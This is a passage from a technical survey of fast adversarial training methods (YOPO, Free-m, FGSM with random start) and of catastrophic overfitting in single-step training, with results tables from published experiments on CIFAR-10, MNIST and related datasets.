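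In a neural network, the layers correspond to moments and the weights to decisions. The costates are the gradients that an ordinary backward pass computes, apart from a minus sign. Adversarial training adds an opponent, but this opponent acts only at the first moment, because the perturbation enters the network only at the first layer. With p defined as above, the attacker has to maximise

$$H_0 = p \cdot f_0(x+\delta,\, \theta_0)$$

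where θ₀ stands for the first layer's weights. No other weights appear in this expression. This is what Zhang and colleagues mean when they write that the perturbation is coupled only to the first layer.

The claim sounds odd because PGD has to differentiate through the whole network. In the NeurIPS reviews of *You Only Propagate Once* (2019), one referee asked why p needs updating at all if only the first layer matters. It needs updating because it carries the influence of every later layer and changes when the perturbation δ changes. The maximum principle is a condition on the optimum, where p is computed at the best perturbation. It doesn't guarantee that a p computed at one perturbation is still accurate at another, so freezing p is an approximation that needs its own justification.

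Another referee pointed out that the theorem assumes functions with two continuous derivatives, whereas the networks in the experiments use ReLU units, which aren't differentiable at zero. The algorithm doesn't depend on the theorem. The slides for *You Only Propagate Once* also present the algorithm as "splitting PGD", which requires only the chain rule.

### Where the frozen gradient goes wrong

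Take the bent two-pixel loss from the first section, with a budget of 0.1:

$$L = 1 + 3\delta_1 - 40\delta_1^2 - \delta_2$$

Suppose the first layer passes both pixels on unchanged, so that p = (3 − 80δ₁, −1). At the original image, p is (3, −1). If p is held at this value, four steps of 0.025 lead to (0.1, −0.1), where the loss is 1.0, no higher than at the start. PGD reached 1.15. YOPO-2-2 recomputes p after two steps, at (0.05, −0.05), and gets (−1, −1). The next two steps therefore reverse direction on the first pixel and end at (0, −0.1), where the loss is 1.1, between the other two results.

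The four frozen steps had the same effect as a single FGSM step of 0.1. This happens whenever the first layer is linear, because J₀ is then constant and each step with the same p is identical. Zhu and colleagues noticed that this applies to Zhang and colleagues' own image experiments, where f₀ is a convolution and therefore linear. With steps of 2/255, the attack in YOPO-5-3 is the same as a five-step attack with steps of 6/255. YOPO-3-5 amounts to three steps of 10/255, each larger than the whole budget of 8/255. The frozen steps therefore add no gradient information in these experiments and only make the attack's steps longer. Zhu and colleagues write that the reasons for the method's success remain "obscure".

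Seidman, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control*, gave the first convergence proof for a version of YOPO that trains only on the final perturbation. In their bound, the attack contributes an error of the form

$$A\,r^{\,mn+1} + B\,(n-1)^2, \qquad 0 < r < 1$$

The part with r comes from stopping the search early, and it shrinks as the total number of steps grows. The part with B comes from the frozen gradient. It is zero when n = 1 and grows with each additional step between passes. More passes always improve the bound, but beyond some point more steps between passes make it worse.

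Seidman and colleagues saw the same pattern on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained for ten epochs with m fixed at 5 or 10, and robust accuracy dropped quickly once n passed a certain value. If the first layer was linear, the combined steps may simply have become too long. The proof doesn't help much in choosing n for a real network, because it excludes ReLU units, assumes that the loss has a single peak within the budget, and contains a constant B that can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

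### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

On MNIST, where the perturbation budget is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, attacks need many steps. Zhang and colleagues found that training with PGD-10 gave only 77.00% robust accuracy under PGD-40. Training with PGD-40 gave 96.56%, and YOPO-5-10 gave 96.27% in about a fifth of the time (250 seconds against more than 1,250). *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) reran the comparison and found a similar speedup (789 seconds against 3,933), but YOPO's robust accuracy was 2.5 points lower than PGD-40's.

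On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues trained two networks, the small PreAct ResNet-18 and the much larger Wide ResNet-34. Robust accuracy in the table is measured under PGD-20, and the training times are for the larger network.

| Training | ResNet-18 clean | ResNet-18 robust | Wide ResNet clean | Wide ResNet robust | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-3 | 88.19% | 32.51% | 90.07% | 39.18% | 1,134 |
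| PGD-5 | 86.63% | 37.78% | 89.65% | 43.85% | 1,574 |
| PGD-10 | 84.82% | 41.61% | 87.30% | 47.04% | 2,713 |
| Free-8 | – | – | 86.29% | 47.00% | 667 |
| YOPO-3-5 | 82.14% | 38.18% | 87.27% | 43.04% | 299 |
| YOPO-5-3 | 83.99% | 44.72% | 86.70% | 47.98% | 476 |

On the Wide ResNet, YOPO-5-3 is slightly more robust than PGD-10 and trains 5.7 times as fast. Less than half of this speedup comes from faster weight updates. Zhang and colleagues trained with PGD for 105 epochs, which they call common practice, and with YOPO for 40. An epoch took about 26 minutes with PGD-10 and 12 with YOPO-5-3, a factor of 2.2, which matches the ratio of 11 passes to five. The remaining factor of 2.6 comes from the shorter schedule.

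Zhang and colleagues suggest that YOPO may need fewer epochs because it also trains on the intermediate perturbations, which PGD training discards. One of the NeurIPS referees objected that no experiment supported this. PGD doesn't seem to need 105 epochs either. On a similar small network, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's 30-epoch PGD-10 run was eight points more robust than the YOPO paper's 105-epoch PGD baseline, even under a stronger attack. The long schedule therefore probably made the baseline slower and less robust. Their FGSM-RS run, which used two passes per update, was about as robust as YOPO-5-3.

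The TRADES experiments are a cleaner test of the frozen gradient because every run lasted 105 epochs. Zhang and colleagues also dropped the intermediate weight gradients here, after finding that they didn't help. On ResNet-18, ordinary TRADES with ten attack steps took 633 minutes and reached 86.14% clean and 44.50% robust accuracy. TRADES-YOPO-3-4 took 259 minutes and reached 87.82% and 46.13%. With only two passes for the attack (TRADES-YOPO-2-5), robust accuracy fell to 42.48%. These results may be fragile, since *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* reports that the original TRADES-YOPO-3-4 code didn't converge in its tests.

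### YOPO and Free-m

With n = 1, YOPO takes one attack step after each pass and also uses the weight gradients from every pass. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe Free-m as "essentially YOPO-m-1". The difference is that Free-m updates the weights after every pass, while YOPO-m-1 adds up the gradients and updates the weights once per minibatch.

Zhang and colleagues wait to update the weights because of momentum, a running average of past updates that most training programs add to each new one. If the weights changed after every pass, this average would fill up with gradients from the same few images, which they warn would make overfitting a serious problem. Waiting also keeps the weights fixed during the attack, so YOPO avoids the stale gradients of Free-m. However, YOPO-m-1 makes only one weight update where Free-m makes m.

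The two groups disagreed about which method was better. Zhang and colleagues ran the official Free-8 code on their Wide ResNet and reported that YOPO-5-3 matched it in about two thirds of the time. Shafahi and colleagues replied that YOPO's published score came from a wider network and larger minibatches (256 images) than their own experiments, and that both changes increase robustness. With both changes, their Free-10 network beat YOPO-5-3 by 0.05 points, or five of the 10,000 test images.

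This reply addresses robustness but not speed. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* reports that YOPO-5-3 took 335 minutes and reached 48.24% robust accuracy, while Free-8 took 640 minutes and reached 47.68%. But both methods put each image through 200 passes (40 × 5 for YOPO-5-3 and 25 × 8 for Free-8 on its usual schedule), which suggests that they need about the same amount of computation. The difference in minutes may therefore come from the software or the minibatch size. A NeurIPS referee had already warned that the reported savings depend heavily on such details, and that each result came from a single training run.

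### Later tests

The same reviews asked for stronger attacks, including some that don't use gradients. Croce and Hein supplied both when they ran AutoAttack on published CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of 8/255:

| Network | Clean | Robust, as first reported | Square Attack alone | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 47.04% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| FGSM-RS | 83.34% | 46.06% | 53.32% | 43.21% |
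| Free-m | 86.11% | 46.19% | 51.95% | 41.47% |
| YOPO | 87.20% | 47.98% | 55.08% | 44.83% |

YOPO and PGD each lost about three points, and YOPO stayed slightly ahead. The gradient-free Square Attack lowered accuracy much less than the full ensemble did, so there is no sign of gradient masking. YOPO's lead of 3.4 points over Free-m doesn't settle the dispute, because the networks differ in more than their training method.

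Since then, YOPO's main problem has been competition from methods that need less computation. Single-step training takes two passes per update, so YOPO-5-3 gets far fewer epochs for the same computation. For a fair comparison, *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) trained YOPO-5-3 for 12 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 36 on ImageNet, compared with 30 and 90 for FGSM-RS. *Fast Propagation is Better* (2023) reports that its single-step method, which trains on sampled parts of the network, beats YOPO in clean accuracy and in robust accuracy under every attack tested. Pan and Yao include Free-m in their benchmark but leave out YOPO.

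Zhu and colleagues compared YOPO with FreeLB on the transformer language model RoBERTa-large. They used everything up to the end of the first transformer block as f₀, making it nonlinear so that the steps through f₀ would not be identical. They also divided the step size by n so that both methods could move the word embeddings equally far. The table gives median scores over five runs on three language tasks. These scores measure ordinary performance, not robustness.

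| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | FreeLB-3 | YOPO-3-2 | YOPO-3-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 85.61 | 88.13 | 87.05 | 87.05 |
| CoLA (is the sentence grammatical?) | 67.57 | 71.12 | 70.40 | 69.91 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 90.69 | 91.42 | 90.44 | 90.69 |

FreeLB scored highest on all three tasks, although its lead was often no bigger than the variation between runs. Increasing the number of updates through f₀ from two to three didn't help on RTE and slightly lowered the score on CoLA. When Zhu and colleagues left YOPO's step size undivided, the gap to FreeLB seemed to shrink, which suggests that longer steps helped more than extra ones. Standard vision transformers would have the same linear-layer problem because they begin with a linear map from image patches to vectors. f₀ would have to include at least one full block for repeated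 updates through it to differ from a single long step.

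## Single-step training from a random start

Free-m and YOPO keep several attack steps per image and try to reduce the computation in each step. Wong and colleagues went back to the single step of FGSM training and asked why it failed when Free-m, which also takes full-budget sign steps, did not. One difference is that Free-m starts from the perturbation left over from the previous minibatch. They saw little reason why a perturbation computed for other images should be a good starting point, so they guessed that the benefit came from starting somewhere other than the unmodified image.

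### The algorithm

Their method, FGSM-RS, does the following for each minibatch:

1. Draw a random perturbation η, with every entry uniformly distributed between −ε and ε.
2. Run one pass on x + η to get the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Take one sign step of size α and clip the result to the budget: $\delta = \Pi\big(\eta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y))\big)$.
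4. Run a second pass on x + δ and update the weights.

Wong and colleagues recommend a step size of α = 1.25ε, which is 10/255 at the usual CIFAR-10 setting of ε = 8/255. If the gradient at a pixel is positive and the random start sets its perturbation to −5/255, the step takes it to 5/255. If the perturbation starts at 3/255, the step takes it to 13/255, which is clipped to 8/255. Every pixel's perturbation ends up with the same sign as its gradient and a size between ε/4 and ε.

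The random draw and the clipping cost almost nothing, so FGSM-RS is as cheap as plain FGSM training.

The idea of a random start was not new. Tramèr and colleagues had tried one in 2017 under the name R+FGSM. Their version first moves every pixel by half the budget in a random direction and then takes an FGSM step of the other half, so each pixel ends at −ε, 0 or ε. Wong and colleagues tested the two differences between the methods separately on MNIST, with a budget of 0.3 and ten random seeds per version (here with α = ε):

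| Start of each pixel | Step size | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| −0.15 or 0.15 (R+FGSM) | 0.15 | 34.58 ± 36.06% |
| −0.15 or 0.15 | 0.30 | 26.53 ± 32.48% |
| Uniform from −0.3 to 0.3 | 0.15 | 72.92 ± 10.40% |
| Uniform from −0.3 to 0.3 (FGSM-RS) | 0.30 | 86.21 ± 0.75% |

The standard deviations in the top two rows are larger than the averages, so those results depended mostly on the seed. The uniform start accounted for most of the improvement, and the full step helped only when combined with it.

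### Starts and step sizes on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, Wong and colleagues trained a PreAct ResNet-18 for 30 epochs at a budget of 8/255 and attacked it with 50-step PGD and ten restarts. Each row is an average over three seeds:

| Start | Step size | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (plain FGSM) | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Zero, stopped early | 8/255 | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| Previous minibatch's perturbation | 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
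| Random | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Random, stopped early | 16/255 | 70.93% | 40.38% |

The results supported the guess about the starting point. Starting from the previous minibatch's perturbation raised robust accuracy from 0% to 42%, and a random start did slightly better. The step size mattered just as much. When Wong and colleagues varied it from 1/255 to 16/255, robust accuracy increased with step size up to 10/255 but was 0% for every step larger than 11/255, so the recommended setting is only slightly below the sizes at which training fails.

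Early stopping recovers some robustness from a failed run. At the end of each epoch, the program attacks a single training minibatch with PGD-5. If accuracy suddenly drops, it stops training and keeps the network from before the drop. That network has about 40% robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy is only about 71%, about 14 points lower than in the full runs.

Wong and colleagues concluded that FGSM-RS is as effective as PGD training, but PGD-7 was more robust in their own experiments. A ResNet-18 trained with PGD-7 for 40 epochs reached 82.46% clean and 50.69% robust accuracy, 4.6 points more robust than FGSM-RS, though training took 69 minutes instead of 12. FGSM-RS compared better with Free-8, which took 21 minutes on the same network and reached 46.18% robust accuracy with 5 points lower clean accuracy. The 46.06% robust accuracy of FGSM-RS also matches the published figures for PGD-7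 and Free-8, and was measured under a stronger attack, but those figures came from other networks trained on much longer schedules.

Results under AutoAttack are similar. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured 42.80% robust accuracy for FGSM-RS. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports 42.86%, compared with 47.26% for PGD-10, which took more than five times as long to train. In the same tests, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than under 50-step PGD by 2.5 points for FGSM-RS and 3.4 points for PGD-10. FGSM-RS is therefore less robust than PGD training, but its measured robustness is no more an artifact of a weak attack.

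### Exact verification on MNIST

Because earlier claims of robustness from single-step training had turned out to be wrong, Wong and colleagues also ran a check that doesn't depend on any attack. They used mixed-integer linear programming, which represents each ReLU unit as a switch that is either on or off. When all the switches are fixed, the network is a linear function, so a solver can search the possible settings and either find a perturbation that changes the label or prove that none exists. This gives the true robust accuracy, whereas an attack gives only an upper limit.

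This works only for small networks. They trained one with two convolutional layers (16 and 32 filters) and a layer of 100 units, at a budget of 0.3, once with FGSM-RS and once with PGD-40:

| Training | Clean | PGD attack, 0.3 | PGD attack, 0.1 | Exact, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-40 | 99.20% | 89.90% | 97.66% | 96.7% |
| FGSM-RS | 99.20% | 88.77% | 97.53% | 96.8% |

At a perturbation budget of 0.1, the PGD attack overestimates the robustness of both networks by only about a percentage point. Their proven robustness is practically equal, although one was trained with two passes per update and the other with 41.

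The result is reassuring but narrow. The proof covers perturbations only a third as large as those used in training, because the solver could not finish in a reasonable time at a budget of 0.3. The solver also can't handle networks as large as those used for CIFAR-10, so their robust accuracy still has to be measured by attacking them.

### How much of the speed comes from the attack?

The paper became known for its training times. In the abstract, Wong and colleagues report training a CIFAR-10 network to 45% robust accuracy in 6 minutes, compared with 10 hours for free adversarial training, though most of that gap is not due to the attack.

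They borrowed two techniques from DAWNBench, a competition for training ordinary networks quickly. The learning rate follows a cyclic schedule, rising in a straight line from zero to a peak over the first half of training and falling back to zero over the second half, which lets a network converge in tens of epochs instead of hundreds. Mixed-precision arithmetic does much of the computation with 16-bit numbers, which recent graphics processors handle much faster. (Andriushchenko and Flammarion train this way too, but they test in full precision, because rounding errors in the gradients can weaken the attack and make a network look more robust than it is.)

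Both techniques work with any kind of adversarial training, so Wong and colleagues applied them to FGSM-RS, Free-8 and PGD-7. They set each method's peak learning rate as high as possible without training diverging, then looked for the smallest number of epochs that gave 45% robust accuracy. The last two rows of the table show the original training programs, timed on the same hardware. For Free-8, each replay counts as a separate epoch.

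| Training | Epochs | Passes per image | Seconds per epoch | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 15 | 30 | 25.36 | 6.34 |
| Free-8 | 80 | 80 | 13.08 | 17.44 |
| PGD-7 | 10 | 80 | 104.94 | 17.49 |
| Free-8, original program | 205 | 205 | 197.77 | 674.39 |
| PGD-7, original program | 205 | 1,640 | 1,456.22 | 4,965.71 |

In the top three rows, one pass over the training set takes about 13 seconds with each method, so total training time is roughly proportional to the number of passes. FGSM-RS is 2.8 times as fast as the other two because it needs 30 passes rather than 80.

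The tie between Free-8 and PGD-7 further weakens the case for free adversarial training. PGD-7 makes eight times as many passes per epoch but needs only an eighth as many epochs, because it benefits much more from the cyclic schedule.

Training with FGSM-RS is about 780 times faster than with the original PGD-7 program. Changing the attack accounts for a factor of 2.8. The remaining factor of about 280 combines a factor of 20 from running 10 epochs instead of 205 and a factor of 14 from other changes that made each epoch faster. Mixed precision probably explains only a small part of that factor of 14, since the original programs also trained a different network. Wong and colleagues timed the same ImageNet training with and without mixed precision, and found that it saved 17% of the time for FGSM-RS and 26% for Free-4.

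The 45% threshold also favors FGSM-RS, whose best result was 46.06%. PGD-7 would have reached a 50% threshold in 69 minutes or less, but FGSM-RS never reached 50% in these experiments.

### Diversity or length?

Wong and colleagues suspected that plain FGSM fails because its training examples are too much alike. A step from the unmodified image changes every pixel by exactly ε up or down (or not at all where the gradient is zero), so the network learns to withstand changes of that size but not smaller ones. A random start spreads the perturbations over the whole range from −ε to ε.

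Some evidence supports this explanation. PGD attacks on a network that had lost its robustness tended to find harmful perturbations between zero and the limit, where the network had never seen training examples. Against a robust network, the perturbations clustered near the limit. The explanation also fits the failure at a step size of 16/255. That step is twice the budget, so it pushes every pixel to the limit wherever it starts, and the random start no longer adds variety.

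Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the idea by training with PGD-10 but moving every pixel of the finished perturbation to −ε or ε, whichever was nearer, before each weight update. The network trained only on corners of the budget, just as in plain FGSM training. It reached 50.64 ± 0.23% robust accuracy, against 50.48 ± 0.20% for ordinary PGD-10, while plain FGSM training fell to zero. Training on corners is evidently harmless if the search finds good corners.

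This rules out the strong version of the diversity explanation, in which a network must train on perturbations from the interior of the budget to become robust to them. Single-step training may still need diverse perturbations even if PGD-10 doesn't, because PGD-10 recomputes the gradient ten times and can adjust to curvature in the loss.

The run that started from the previous minibatch's perturbation also fits poorly with the diversity explanation. The network reached 42% robust accuracy, but if the run began with a perturbation of zero, as Free-m does, steps of exactly ε could only produce the values −ε, 0 and ε.

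#### The lemma on length

Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed that the random start helps for a more mundane reason, namely that it makes the perturbation shorter. They measure length in the ordinary Euclidean sense, as the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. An FGSM perturbation of d pixel values has length √d · ε, the greatest possible within the budget. For FGSM-RS with a step size α between 0 and 2ε, they prove that

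$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|_2^2 = d\left(-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}\right)$$

The expected length is at most the square root of this, and very close to it for images with thousands of pixel values.

The formula is easy to check for α = 1.25ε. Take a pixel with a positive gradient and measure everything in units of ε. The start is uniform between −1 and 1, and the step adds 1.25. Any start above −0.25 ends at the limit of 1 after clipping, which happens with probability 0.625. The remaining starts end up evenly spread between 0.25 and 1, where the average square is 0.4375. The overall average is

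$$0.625 \times 1 + 0.375 \times 0.4375 \approx 0.789$$

and its square root is 0.888. At a budget of 8/255, FGSM-RS perturbations are therefore about as long as FGSM perturbations with a step of 7.1/255. With α = ε the equivalent step is 6.5/255, and with α = 2ε it is the full 8/255. So the length explanation also accounts for the failure at a step of 16/255.

The perturbation's length matters because FGSM relies on a linear approximation of the loss. For a smooth function, the error of that approximation grows roughly with the square of the distance, so cutting the average squared length by 21% should cut the error by about the same proportion. ReLU networks aren't smooth, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion checked this on CIFAR-10 by setting varying fractions of a perturbation's entries to zero. This shortened the perturbation without reducing the largest change to any pixel, and the linear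 approximation improved markedly.

If length is what counts, randomness should be unnecessary, and a slightly smaller FGSM step should do the same job. They tried it at a budget of 8/255, with early stopping and five seeds:

| Training | Step size | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 8/255 | 36.35 ± 1.74% |
| Plain FGSM | 7/255 | 45.35 ± 0.48% |
| FGSM-RS | 10/255 | 45.60 ± 0.19% |

Cutting the step by one unit recovers nearly all the benefit of the random start. PGD-2 training gained nothing from random starts. It reached 48.43% from the unmodified image with steps of ε/2, and 48.07% from a random start with the step size doubled to compensate.

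#### Problems with the length explanation

The comparison at 7/255 shows that the two methods are equally good at their best, but it doesn't show whether they are equally stable, because early stopping hides collapses.

The random start seems to do more than shorten the perturbation. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own experiments without early stopping, plain FGSM training worked up to a budget of 6/255 and FGSM-RS up to 9/255. By the lemma, FGSM-RS perturbations at 9/255 are as long as plain FGSM perturbations at 8/255, where plain FGSM collapses.

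In the argument from linearity, the perturbation's length is also measured from the unmodified image, but FGSM-RS computes its gradient at the random start. A calculation like the one above gives a distance of about 0.95ε per pixel from the random start to the final perturbation, so the step over which the loss is assumed to be linear is only about 5% shorter than in plain FGSM.

The MNIST comparison with R+FGSM also favors the diversity explanation over one based on perturbation length. R+FGSM leaves about half the pixels unchanged and moves the others by ε, so its mean squared perturbation per pixel is 0.5ε². For FGSM-RS with a step of ε, the mean is 0.67ε², so its perturbations are longer, yet it was far more reliable. These figures ignore the valid pixel range, which matters on MNIST because so many pixels are completely black.

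Later work produced more direct counterexamples. *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) showed that stronger noise without clipping prevents collapse at budgets where FGSM-RS fails, even though the average squared perturbation per pixel is 2.33ε², nearly three times that of FGSM-RS. Niu and colleagues likewise add noise to the image and then take a full FGSM step. This also avoids collapse without shortening the perturbation. They found that the noise made the loss more linear around the image.

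Andriushchenko and Flammarion were probably right that linearity is what matters, and shortening the step is one way to stay in the region where the loss is nearly linear. The later results suggest that training on noisy images can also enlarge that region, which would explain why a random start helps more than the lemma predicts.

### Where the random start stops working

Wong and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 only at a budget of 8/255, which turned out to be close to the limit of their method. De Jorge and colleagues trained the same type of network at a range of budgets without early stopping, using three seeds each. The table shows robust accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts at the budget used in training:

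| Dataset | Training | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 | 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 79.35% | 67.11% | 56.33% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM-RS | 78.64% | 66.12% | 54.87% | 46.08% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD-10 | 79.47% | 68.29% | 58.85% | 51.33% | 45.02% |
| CIFAR-100 | FGSM | 51.30% | 39.70% | 10.93% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | FGSM-RS | 50.13% | 38.36% | 30.82% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
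| SVHN | FGSM | 86.50% | 13.61% | 0.56% | 0.26% | 0.07% |
| SVHN | FGSM-RS | 86.16% | 71.28% | 0.11% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

On each dataset, the random start lets single-step training work at roughly one more of the tested perturbation sizes. It still fails by 10/255 on CIFAR-10, 8/255 on CIFAR-100 and 6/255 on SVHN. A first test on SVHN at 8/255 would therefore have suggested that the method didn't work.

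At small perturbation budgets, where plain FGSM training doesn't collapse, the random start makes the network slightly less robust. On CIFAR-10, the drop in robust accuracy grows from 0.7 points at 2/255 to 1.5 points at 6/255, while clean accuracy rises by 0.5 to 1.4 points. We would expect this from training on shorter, weaker perturbations, so the lemma describes a real effect.

Stopping early helps FGSM-RS at larger perturbation budgets, but the model is still less robust than one trained with PGD-10. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion got 22.24% robust accuracy from FGSM-RS with early stopping and 30.65% from PGD-10.

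The limit also depends on the network. Niu and colleagues report that FGSM-RS at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the setting in which it had succeeded, left a WideResNet-28-10 with 0.00% robust accuracy. Results on ImageNet conflict. At 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw FGSM-RS collapse after about three epochs, while plain FGSM reached 20.6% robust accuracy. De Jorge and colleagues saw the reverse, with 16.49% for FGSM-RS and 0.08% for plain FGSM. Andriushchenko and Flammarion lacked the resources to repeat their ImageNet runs with several seeds, so which method failed may have been due to chance.

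Longer schedules also make FGSM-RS more likely to collapse, according to two other groups cited by de Jorge and colleagues. The short cyclic schedule lasts 30 epochs or fewer, which may be too short for a collapse to occur. Pan and Yao trained every method in their benchmark for 100 epochs and kept the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on held-out images, so that a collapse would not ruin the result. FGSM-RS averaged 43.09% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, but its standard deviation over three seeds was 5.33 points, the second-largest of all the methods they tested. PGD training with weight averaging was 7.4 points more robust, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, but took 3.7 times as long.

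FGSM-RS made single-step training usable but not dependable. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, lists the random start among a series of remedies for catastrophic overfitting and observes that the failure has come back in another form after each one.

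## Catastrophic overfitting: how single-step training fails

Single-step training usually works at first. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked one collapse in a ResNet-18 they trained on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at a budget of 8/255. For more than twenty epochs, the average loss under PGD was at most 5% above the loss under FGSM, so the single step found perturbations almost as harmful as those PGD found with many more steps. Then, around epoch 23, test accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

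Clean accuracy does not reveal catastrophic overfitting and may even improve. In a run that Pan tracked, it rose from 73% to 80% while accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%. Accuracy under FGSM can exceed clean accuracy. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, Kim, Lee and Lee (2021) trained networks with FGSM-RS for 200 epochs, using three seeds. The collapsed networks averaged 84.5% on clean test images and 95.1% on the same images under FGSM.

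Long PGD runs also lose robustness on test images, but over many epochs, a problem called robust overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw a slight decline of this kind even in FGSM runs where they had prevented the collapse, so they treat the two as separate problems. A collapse isn't always permanent. One run by Kim and colleagues lost its robustness at epoch 22, regained it around epoch 45 and lost it for good around epoch 72.

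### Gradient alignment

FGSM finds the worst perturbation if the gradient is the same everywhere within the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure how close a network comes to this with gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a randomly shifted copy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)\Big]$$

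Each entry of η is uniformly distributed between −ε and ε. For the linear two-pixel loss in the first section, the gradient is (3, −1) everywhere, so the alignment is 1. For the bent loss, the gradient is (3 − 80δ₁, −1). If the random shift moves the first pixel by 0.05, the gradient becomes (−1, −1), and its cosine with (3, −1) is −0.45. If the shift is −0.05, the cosine is 0.98. Averaged over all shifts within the budget of 0.1, the alignment is about 0.46.

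In the collapsing ResNet-18, alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, and the cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations dropped similarly. When gradients are this unreliable, the FGSM step produces a harmless perturbation, as Tramèr and colleagues had described. Training on FGSM perturbations had kept the network close to linear, but the attack stopped working once that linearity was lost.

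A new network doesn't start in this state, so training has to produce the bend. The ResNet-18 had an alignment of 0.85 before training, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion prove that a very wide one-layer convolutional network with random weights can't have an alignment below 0.5.

They observed this in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, trained with FGSM at 10/255. After the collapse, one filter had become a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector known to amplify fine-grained noise. Its weights kept growing, while those of the other filters didn't. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about where it had been before the collapse.

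Each filter feeds one ReLU unit per image patch, and only active units contribute to the gradient. On an ordinary image, the Laplace filter's output was mostly negative, so nearly all its units were off. A little random noise switched on almost half of them. Suppose that 2 of 100 units are on for the original image and 50 for the noisy copy, all with equal weight. At most two units are on in both cases, so the cosine between the two gradients is at most 2/√(2 × 50) = 0.2.

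Andriushchenko and Flammarion couldn't find any such filter in deep networks, and the damage there seems to be spread out. In a collapsed ResNet-18, Pan took the 20% of weight tensors that had changed most and restored their values from before the collapse. Accuracy under PGD-10 rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% for the healthy network.

### Distortion along the attack direction

Kim and colleagues found that a collapsed network classifies an image correctly both before the attack and after the full FGSM step, but often misclassifies it partway along the step, so a smaller perturbation does more harm than a larger one in the same direction. They define distortion as the share of images misclassified somewhere along the step, among those the network classifies correctly at both ends, and they estimate it by testing 100 points along each step.

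Distortion appeared with the first collapse at epoch 22, disappeared when robustness came back, and returned at the second collapse. It stayed at zero in networks trained with two-step PGD or with TRADES. During the second collapse, the perturbations that PGD-7 found also became smaller on average, as expected if the weak spots lie inside the budget, and the squared length of the gradient grew to about 35 times its earlier value. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) also reports that small perturbations do more damage than large ones, and suggests that new decision boundaries form around the perturbed images.

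To test whether distortion causes the collapse, Kim and colleagues checked several points along each FGSM step and trained on the nearest one that fooled the network. Training then stayed stable for 200 epochs. It still collapsed when they instead gave every image the average perturbation size that the successful run had used in that epoch, so the perturbations had to be sized for each image, not just made smaller overall.

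*SORA* examines the distortion at a wider range of step sizes and calls the result epsilon overfitting. A collapsed network trained at 8/255 had low accuracy under an FGSM step of 2/255 but high accuracy at 6/255. Steps in the opposite direction should make an image easier to classify, but accuracy was high at −2/255 and low at −6/255. Some of the perturbed images used to train such a network are "abnormal", meaning they have a lower loss than the original image.

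*SORA* attributes catastrophic overfitting to perturbations that have a fixed, fairly large size and too little variety. But a fixed size can't be enough to cause it, because Andriushchenko and Flammarion's PGD-10 training on the corners of the budget produced a robust network. The fixed size seems to be dangerous only when a single gradient chooses the direction. *SORA*'s tests also suggest that the right size matters more than variety. On a set of medical images, drawing a random step size for each pixel changed accuracy under PGD-10 by only 0.2 points, but removing the rule that adapts the step size to the loss reduced accuracy from 45.6% to 17.2%.

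### Easy features in the data

None of this explains why the loss bends in the first place. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, argue that the answer lies in the data, and they support this by causing collapses on purpose. They added a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 image, with a different pattern v for each class:

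$$\tilde{x} = x + \beta\, v(y)$$

Every entry of v is 1 or −1, so β is the strength of the pattern. An attacker needs a budget above β to reverse the pattern at any pixel. The patterns are smooth and coarse, like much of the content of natural photographs, so the image interferes with them.

At budgets of 4/255 and 6/255, where plain FGSM training is normally stable, the outcome now depended on β. When β was far below the budget, the network did not use the patterns and trained as usual. When it was far above, the network classified the images robustly from the patterns alone. When the two were about equal, training collapsed and robust accuracy fell to zero. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues induced collapse in the same way on CIFAR-100, SVHN and two reduced versions of ImageNet.

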